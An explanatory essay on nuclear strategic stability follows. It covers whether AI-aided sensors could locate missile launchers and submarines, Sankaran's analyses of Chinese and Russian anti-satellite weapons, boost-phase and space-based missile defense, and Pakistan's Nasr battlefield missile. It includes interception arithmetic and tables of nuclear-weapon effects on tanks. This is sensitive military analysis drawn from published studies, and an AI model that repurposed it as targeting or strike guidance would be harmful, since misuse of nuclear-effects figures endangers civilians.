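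Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would solve much of the problem, but an enemy might block the signals or divert the warhead. For this reason, the United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive such updates. Press considers the policy wise and recalls an expert who wished America's enemies would let their missiles accept updates because "we'd be in there in a minute." Current ballistic warheads also cannot maneuver once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch.

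Drones that stayed near the launchers could avoid the long flight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests they could provide persistent surveillance to guide attacks. But they would have to survive strong air defenses, and in 2024 Fetter and Sankaran described the combat drones meant for such missions as early experiments.

An older study, Li Bin's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, tempers both camps' claims. Li, of Tsinghua University, doubted that a proposed American radar system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But because the American arsenal was so large, he could not guarantee that the missiles would survive a nuclear attack. North Korea has fewer resources for hiding its missiles, although Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help it deceive American programs.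 Fetter and Sankaran's optimism about concealment applies best to large, technically advanced states. That fits Lieber and Press's prediction that the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear powers will widen.

### Searching an ocean

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers of ocean while staying within range of targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a sensor that can reliably detect a submarine up to 5 kilometers away. A drone carrying it at 120 kilometers an hour would sweep a strip 10 kilometers wide and 2,880 kilometers long each day, or 28,800 square kilometers. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in continuous operation. The same search would take about 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of that speed, and continuous coverage from floating sensors would take millions of them.

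A daily scan would also not be enough to track a submarine. A submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots travels about 220 kilometers a day, so something would have to follow it after each detection. Fetter and Sankaran argue that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

The 5-kilometer range is optimistic. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only 10 times farther away. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a submarine from a few hundred meters away. The best quantum sensors might reach a few kilometers, if engineers could separate the submarine's signal from natural changes in the field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signals those sensors can detect. Quantum sensors would be more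 useful in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, though a submarine could release cheap magnetic decoys there.

The calculation is for finding American submarines. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate closer to home, as Winter-Levy notes, so the United States would have less water to search. If a patrol area were 3 million square kilometers, the search would need only about 100 drones by the same calculation, but they would have to operate where the enemy could attack them. The Cold War successes that Press cites also owed much to noisy Soviet submarines and to the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which the submarines had to cross to reach the open Atlantic.

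Pimpale expects large satellite constellations to expose submarines, using radar to detect their wakes and lasers to detect their hulls down to 200 meters in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran's analysis casts doubt on the radar method. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimeters, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters raises no detectable waves.

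Sanchez (2026) is also skeptical. In the newest academic study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, he examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, would improve detection, and that it would do so gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same new sensors and drones to protect their submarines from pursuers. An attacker also has almost no margin for error, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

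### What better AI could change

Fetter and Sankaran's evidence on machine learning, most of it from 2012 to 2022, has become outdated faster than the rest of their article. To show that progress might slow, they cite a 2020 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues called continued progress along existing lines "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" because its demand for computing power grew so quickly. Thompson's team thought progress would require more efficient methods.

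Efficiency has since improved, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Pimpale also finds that AI abilities have grown at roughly the same rate across various fields. The prospect of a slowdown is no longer a good reason to dismiss the use of AI to find missiles. But general progress does not show whether a classifier can recognize a camouflaged launcher in a radar image, or whether it reports low confidence when it is wrong.

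Better models could plausibly fix the weakness in the Air Force test by learning from simulated views from every angle. They could also combine radar images with intercepted signals, reduce false targets and follow more vehicles at once. But they could not change how closely a disguised truck resembles an ordinary one, how long a missile takes to reach its target or how much ocean must be searched. Defenders would also have cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and Winter-Levy adds that launchers could drive faster.

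Pimpale argues that AI could overcome some of these limits indirectly, by making military hardware cheaper. He thinks automated engineering could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, so that a country leading in AI could afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors while its rivals could not keep up. His own figures make a tenfold cut look difficult. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials and physical labor, by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale does expect savings there, because component prices include a lot of engineering work.

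Cheaper hardware would also matter less for finding missile trucks than for finding submarines. At ICEYE's prices, a thousand small radar satellites would cost $5 billion to $10 billion before launch, which the United States could afford even if AI did not lower the price. For a fleet of 100,000 underwater drones, a large fall in cost could change what a navy attempts.

Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any state could gain a lasting advantage, because rivals would respond to each advance. Their four steps explain why an attacker should lack confidence in a first strike, but the defender cannot know how well the attacker's secret programs work. Press notes that even skeptics of AI concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces can survive. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to take dangerous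 risks with AI, such as automating early warning. Such states may also build more missiles, as Fetter and Sankaran fear, even if no one can find their existing ones.

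## Satellite attacks, missile defense and nuclear rivalry in Asia

Sankaran began comparing what weapons can do with what governments fear from them long before he wrote about machine learning, and AI has almost no part in the arguments described here. In 2014 he argued that China could gain little by attacking American satellites, and that Pakistan's new short-range nuclear missile was a poor way to counter an Indian invasion. In 2022 he and Fetter proposed a defense against North Korean missiles that they thought would worry Russia and China less than the existing one.

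### What China would gain by destroying satellites

In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, about 850 kilometers up, with a missile fired from a mobile launcher. In 2013 it sent a rocket much higher. China called the launch a scientific experiment, but an unnamed US defense official believed it was an anti-satellite weapon test. Tellis (2014), of the Carnegie Endowment, told two House subcommittees that China's growing ability to attack satellites posed a real danger to American military superiority in the region.

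Sankaran (2014) argued in *Limits of the Chinese Antisatellite Threat to the United States* that the danger was much smaller. Imaging satellites orbit below 1,000 kilometers, where Chinese missiles can reach them. But GPS navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometers, and most military communication and early-warning satellites orbit at about 36,000. Sankaran calculated that a Chinese intercontinental missile fired straight up with a light, 250-kilogram payload would climb to only about 15,000 kilometers.

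China would therefore need space rockets to attack the higher satellites. Fueling these rockets takes time and is visible to American satellites. China had also launched all its high-orbit missions from one site with three launch pads. Between 2008 and 2012, these launches were about a month and a half apart on average, and never less than 15 days apart. At the average pace, six launches would take more than seven months.

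Sankaran chose GPS to test what a successful attack would achieve. A receiver needs signals from at least four satellites, and its accuracy depends on how widely they are spread across the sky. He simulated 72 hours of coverage around Taiwan and removed satellites at the worst moment for American forces. Accuracy fell below the acceptable level for 5 minutes with five satellites gone and for 95 minutes with six gone. This gap returned at the same time each day, so American forces could plan around it. An attacker would have to destroy ten or more satellites to cause a lasting loss. Ships and aircraft also carry inertial navigation, and crews could switch to laser-guided bombs.

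Sankaran also argued that aircraft could replace imaging satellites, since their radars and receivers work from 160 to 550 kilometers away. This argument is weaker, and Fetter and Sankaran later undercut it by describing radar aircraft as vulnerable to air defenses in a war. They also report that China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, so its launch record from 2008 to 2012 is no longer a good guide to how fast it could attack.

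The GPS result has held up better because it depends mainly on the number and arrangement of the satellites. Burdette (2025) notes the conventional wisdom that attackers still have overwhelming advantages in space. Burdette's reassessment of a Taiwan war treats whether satellites have substitutes separately from whether constellations can survive an attack. That distinction is useful because Sankaran's case for survival is stronger than his case for substitutes.

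### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Sankaran had a different reason to doubt that China would attack communication satellites. After such an attack, American ships near Taiwan could still talk to one another by radio, but they could lose much of their contact with Washington. China would want American leaders to order the fleet home, but it would have cut the link that carries such an order. A commander without guidance might also act more rashly.

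Attacks on early-warning satellites would be even more dangerous. Regional missile defenses also use data from these satellites, so China might blind the satellites to help its conventional missiles reach American bases and ships. American leaders could see their loss as the first step of a nuclear attack. They would also lose the option of launch under attack, because American doctrine requires two independent types of sensor to confirm an attack first (dual phenomenology). They might then fear losing their land-based missiles before they could use them.

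Some Chinese analysts apparently saw this very differently. In 2012 Frank Rose, a State Department official, said a number of Chinese defense intellectuals had argued that shooting down American nuclear warning satellites would be "de-escalatory." Sankaran cited the remark as a reason for talks and proposed rules that would ban attacks on these satellites even in wartime.

American attacks could create the same confusion in Beijing. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers before China could use them to fire conventional missiles at Guam or aircraft carriers, and might destroy nuclear weapons in the process. Chinese leaders could not be sure that this was an accident, or that their other nuclear forces would be spared. They would still have their silos and submarines after losing some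 regional missiles, so they would feel much more pressure to use nuclear weapons if American strikes also hit command posts or intercontinental launchers.

Part of Sankaran's reassurance about satellites is that the United States could destroy Chinese space rockets while crews were fueling them. But that would mean bombing the Chinese mainland, possibly before China had attacked anything in space. Attacking mobile anti-satellite launchers could be worse, because the missile China used in its 2007 anti-satellite test belonged to the DF-21 family, which has included nuclear versions.

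Russia's reasons for building anti-satellite weapons also combine conventional and nuclear fears. In November 2021 it destroyed one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris. The head of US Space Command said that Russia's weapons undermined strategic stability, but Russian leaders and analysts argue that they restore it, as Sankaran explained in *Russia's Anti-Satellite Weapons* (Arms Control Today, 2022).

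His longer study, *Russia's anti-satellite weapons* (2022), draws on Russian military writing to identify two motives. Russian officers want a hedge in case American experiments in space produce a breakthrough. They also want to offset Western air power, since satellites supply the targeting and navigation data for American and NATO precision weapons. Thornton and Miron's *Russian military space‑related capabilities* also finds that the Russian military regards anti-satellite weapons as a way to impose restraint on NATO. Military writing is better evidence of how officers justify a weapon than of when their government would use it.

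### Protection in numbers

The Soviet Union planned to disrupt American command and control by destroying a few valuable satellites. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute report *Taking Leo Off the Board* (2026), this strategy depended partly on the United States having so few satellites. To address this weakness, Fetter and Sankaran propose using thousands of small satellites in low orbit.

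They calculate that with 30,000 Starlink satellites, about two dozen would be high in the sky above any point on Earth. SpaceX now has more than 10,000, which would put about eight overhead on average. An attacker who destroyed those eight would gain only minutes before others arrived. Each Starlink satellite costs about $250,000 to build and weighs 260 kilograms. At the article's lowest current launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, launching one adds about $390,000. A missile able to destroy the satellite would almost certainly cost more, and a single SpaceX rocket could launch 60 replacements.

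Besides communications, such satellites could take over the detection of missile launches, using small infrared sensors in low orbit. Starlink satellites could also broadcast navigation signals about a thousand times stronger than those of GPS and therefore much harder to jam. Those signals would still depend on GPS because Starlink satellites use it to determine their own positions. The company Xona Space plans a separate constellation of more than 300 navigation satellites that would not depend on GPS.

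Having many satellites offers less protection against a nuclear detonation or a cyberattack. Sankaran's current project examines the danger of a nuclear detonation. Fetter and Sankaran count cyber weapons among the five technologies most likely to affect nuclear stability. They attribute the danger to the size and complexity of modern software. Operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and flaws in them can let an intruder damage or control equipment remotely.

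An intruder in nuclear command and control might block a launch order, hide a real attack or create a false warning. A constellation of identical satellites could make intrusion easier, since all of them might run the same flawed software. Fetter and Sankaran propose protecting the links between satellites and the ground against intrusion and jamming. This would help, but it would not stop an attacker who entered through the company's computers.

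A cyberattack can also be harder to interpret than a missile attack. A government that finds foreign code in its warning network may not know whether the intruder wants to read the data or switch off the network. As with the early-warning satellites, an operation with a limited purpose could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

### Stopping North Korean missiles without alarming Russia and China

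The main American defense against long-range missiles tries to hit warheads in space, in the middle of their flight. No air slows light objects there, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An interceptor has to pick out the warhead from everything that travels with it. In their 2022 article in *International Security*, Sankaran and Fetter argued that this system remained unproven and could not defeat the simple, cheap countermeasures available to North Korea. Russia and China nevertheless feared that it threatened their own deterrents.

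They favored interceptors carried by aircraft that would hit North Korean missiles during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and has not yet released its decoys. But the phase lasts only three to five minutes, so the aircraft would have to patrol close to the launch site. That may be possible off the coast of a small country like North Korea. Missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China would be out of range, so those countries would have less to fear from the interceptors.

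Stein, Lewis and Lair explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that hitting a rocket late may not be enough, because the warhead can survive and fall short of its target, perhaps on another country. Interceptors usually have to strike seconds or tens of seconds before the engines stop. North Korea has tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles since 2023. These generally burn out sooner than liquid-fuel ones, so aircraft would need to fly closer or carry faster interceptors.

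Supporters of a wider defense want it to cover Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korea's. They argue that destroying even some of those missiles could save many lives, and would make a small attack less attractive because the attacker would not know which warheads would get through. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that interceptors in orbit could cost less than the Soviet missiles they would offset. Launch prices have since fallen from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to a few thousand dollars or less.

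President Donald Trump adopted the wider goal in January 2025 with an executive order calling for a plan that would include large numbers of space-based interceptors. When the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked Sankaran about what was then called "Iron Dome for America," he replied that some limited defense made sense but that "expanding the scope might divert resources from other vital efforts," according to the Strauss Center's *The Iron Dome in America* (2025). *Bombing to Provoke* also focuses mainly on diverted resources.

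The program, now called Golden Dome, was still at an early stage in September 2026. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, has given few details about its parts, so Stein and colleagues estimated the number of interceptors from public data. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, and at any moment most are too far from a launch to help. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time available for it to fly. That time is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and decide to fire.

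The table applies this rule to an interceptor that travels at 4 kilometers per second, the speed they consider most feasible. It shows about how many satellites, evenly spaced around the Earth, would be needed for one to be within reach. These estimates ignore acceleration and the reduction in satellites from leaving the far north and south uncovered.

| Missile | Burn time | Satellites needed with 45 seconds to release | Satellites needed with 15 seconds to release |
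|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean Hwasong-15 | 289 seconds | 170 | 135 |
| Russian Topol | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,350 | 1,400 |

Defending against ten missiles launched together from one place would require about ten times as many satellites as defending against one, and sending two interceptors at each missile would double that number. In their fuller model, Stein and colleagues find that constellations would range from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year, so a $100 billion constellation would cost another $20 billion a year.

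Faster release would cut these numbers, but Stein and colleagues say that a 15-second release would require better sensors and highly automated command and control, with effectively no time for a person to decide. The system might then fire at a peaceful space launch.

Space-based interceptors also lack the main political advantage of the aircraft. Satellites that pass over North Korea also pass over other countries, and China's large new silo fields near Yumen and Hami lie at about North Korea's latitude. Chinese planners would have good reason to see a constellation built against North Korea as a threat to their own missiles.

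Boost-glide vehicles fly at 40 to 50 kilometers, too low for American midcourse interceptors, which cannot engage targets below about 100 kilometers because heat from the atmosphere would blind their sensors. Defenses that work at lower altitudes protect only small areas, such as an airfield. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that glide vehicles should strengthen deterrence, since Russia and China can be more confident of retaliating and have less need to build more missiles. But a rocket has to launch each glide vehicle, and an effective boost-phase defense in space would threaten that rocket, making Russia and China less confident that they could retaliate.

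Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could defeat such a defense with readily available countermeasures. That would make it less useful for limiting damage, but not necessarily less provocative. Russian and Chinese planners could still prepare for the worst case, as American planners did in the 1960s.

### Pakistan's short-range missile

Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a truck-launched missile with a range of about 60 kilometers, in 2011. Pakistan designed it to counter an Indian plan known as Cold Start, under which several armored groups would quickly seize strips of Pakistani territory after a terrorist attack in India. India would try to keep the operation too small to provoke nuclear retaliation. Pakistan wanted a nuclear weapon that it could plausibly use even against a small invasion.

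General Khalid Kidwai, who long ran Pakistan's nuclear planning organization, defended the Nasr missile in Washington in 2015. He said that its main purpose was "to ensure that war will not break out" and that it left no room for conventional war. A defense of the missile in South Asian Voices quotes him as saying that India would "think twice, if not ten times." By this reasoning, the Nasr can serve its purpose by deterring war, even if it could not win a battle.

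In *Destroying Pakistan to deter India?* (2014), Sankaran calculated how many weapons, and of what size, Pakistan would need to stop an Indian armored column, and how many Pakistanis would die. He concluded that the civilian toll would defeat the purpose of using the missile on the battlefield, and that any value it had would come from the threat to India's cities and garrisons.

Nayyar and Mian (2015), in *Searching for Method in the Madness*, give figures for a single weapon that explodes 400 meters above tanks spaced 100 meters apart. If the tanks were 300 meters apart, each would occupy nine times as much ground, so a weapon would affect only about a ninth as many. The last two columns show the figures adjusted for this wider spacing.

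| Yield in kilotons | Tanks destroyed by blast, 100 m apart | Tanks disabled by radiation, 100 m apart | Destroyed, 300 m apart | Disabled, 300 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 5 | 32 |
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 7 | 40 |

Destroying 100 tanks by blast would take four perfectly aimed 5-kiloton weapons at the closer spacing and 29 at the wider one. Kidwai spoke of eight or nine Indian groups advancing at once. The radiation figures are more favorable to Pakistan because one weapon could disable many closely spaced crews. But radiation sickness may take hours or longer to disable a crew, and the crew could keep fighting until then.

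Pakistan would explode these weapons on or near its own territory. Sankaran's longer article, *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy*, warns of civilian casualties possibly in the tens of thousands. A published exchange about it, *Battling over Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Weapons* (2016), summarizes his argument as predicting hundreds of thousands of immediate deaths. The toll would depend on how many weapons Pakistan used, how close they fell to towns and whether residents had left. Even the lower figure makes it hard to believe that Pakistan would carry out the threat in response to a shallow invasion, though its leaders might accept such losses if they thought the country's survival was at stake.

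Sankaran also doubted that India's invasion plan, Cold Start, was real. In *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, he traced much of what people believed about it to two partly speculative articles from 2004. India had not broken up its three large strike forces, and its tank fleet had grown only from 3,898 to about 4,000 in 11 years. Its air force did not want to spend a war supporting the army in a few narrow areas. This was good evidence that India was not ready to carry out the plan in 2014, but not that the army had abandoned the idea. In 2017, India's army chief publicly confirmed that Cold Start existed.

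Moving nuclear missiles close to the border also means that a local commander who is losing a battle may want to fire them before the enemy overruns the launchers. Sankaran feared that Pakistan would give such commanders launch authority in advance. Defenders of the Nasr reply that control stays with the national leadership. But those leaders can also be misinformed. In 2008 a prisoner telephoned Pakistan's president, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its army and air force on their highest alert.

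Sankaran argued that if Pakistan still wanted to threaten an invading army, it could fire its existing missiles on steeper paths to cover the same 60 kilometers. It could also explode a 15-kiloton warhead higher up so that its strongest blast covered the same area as that of a 5-kiloton one. This would save Pakistan the cost of a new missile, but it would not spare civilians, because the weaker blast that can wreck houses would reach roughly 40 percent farther than the smaller weapon's and cover about twice the area.

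The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan tested some of these claims. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in early May India began air strikes across Pakistan, as The Nation (2025) reported. India's foreign secretary later told members of parliament that Pakistan had sent no nuclear signals during the conflict, according to Down To Earth's *Nuclear weapons cannot be relied on to keep peace*. He represented one of the two combatants, so his account may be incomplete.

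The strikes count against Kidwai's broadest claim, since the Nasr did not prevent a war or close the space for a conventional one. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it deters a ground invasion. India did not send armored columns across the border, and fear of nuclear use may have been one reason. But India may have preferred air power, which put fewer of its soldiers at risk and suited an air force that had never liked Cold Start. The Nasr, a 60-kilometer missile for use against tanks, could not counter an attack from the air.
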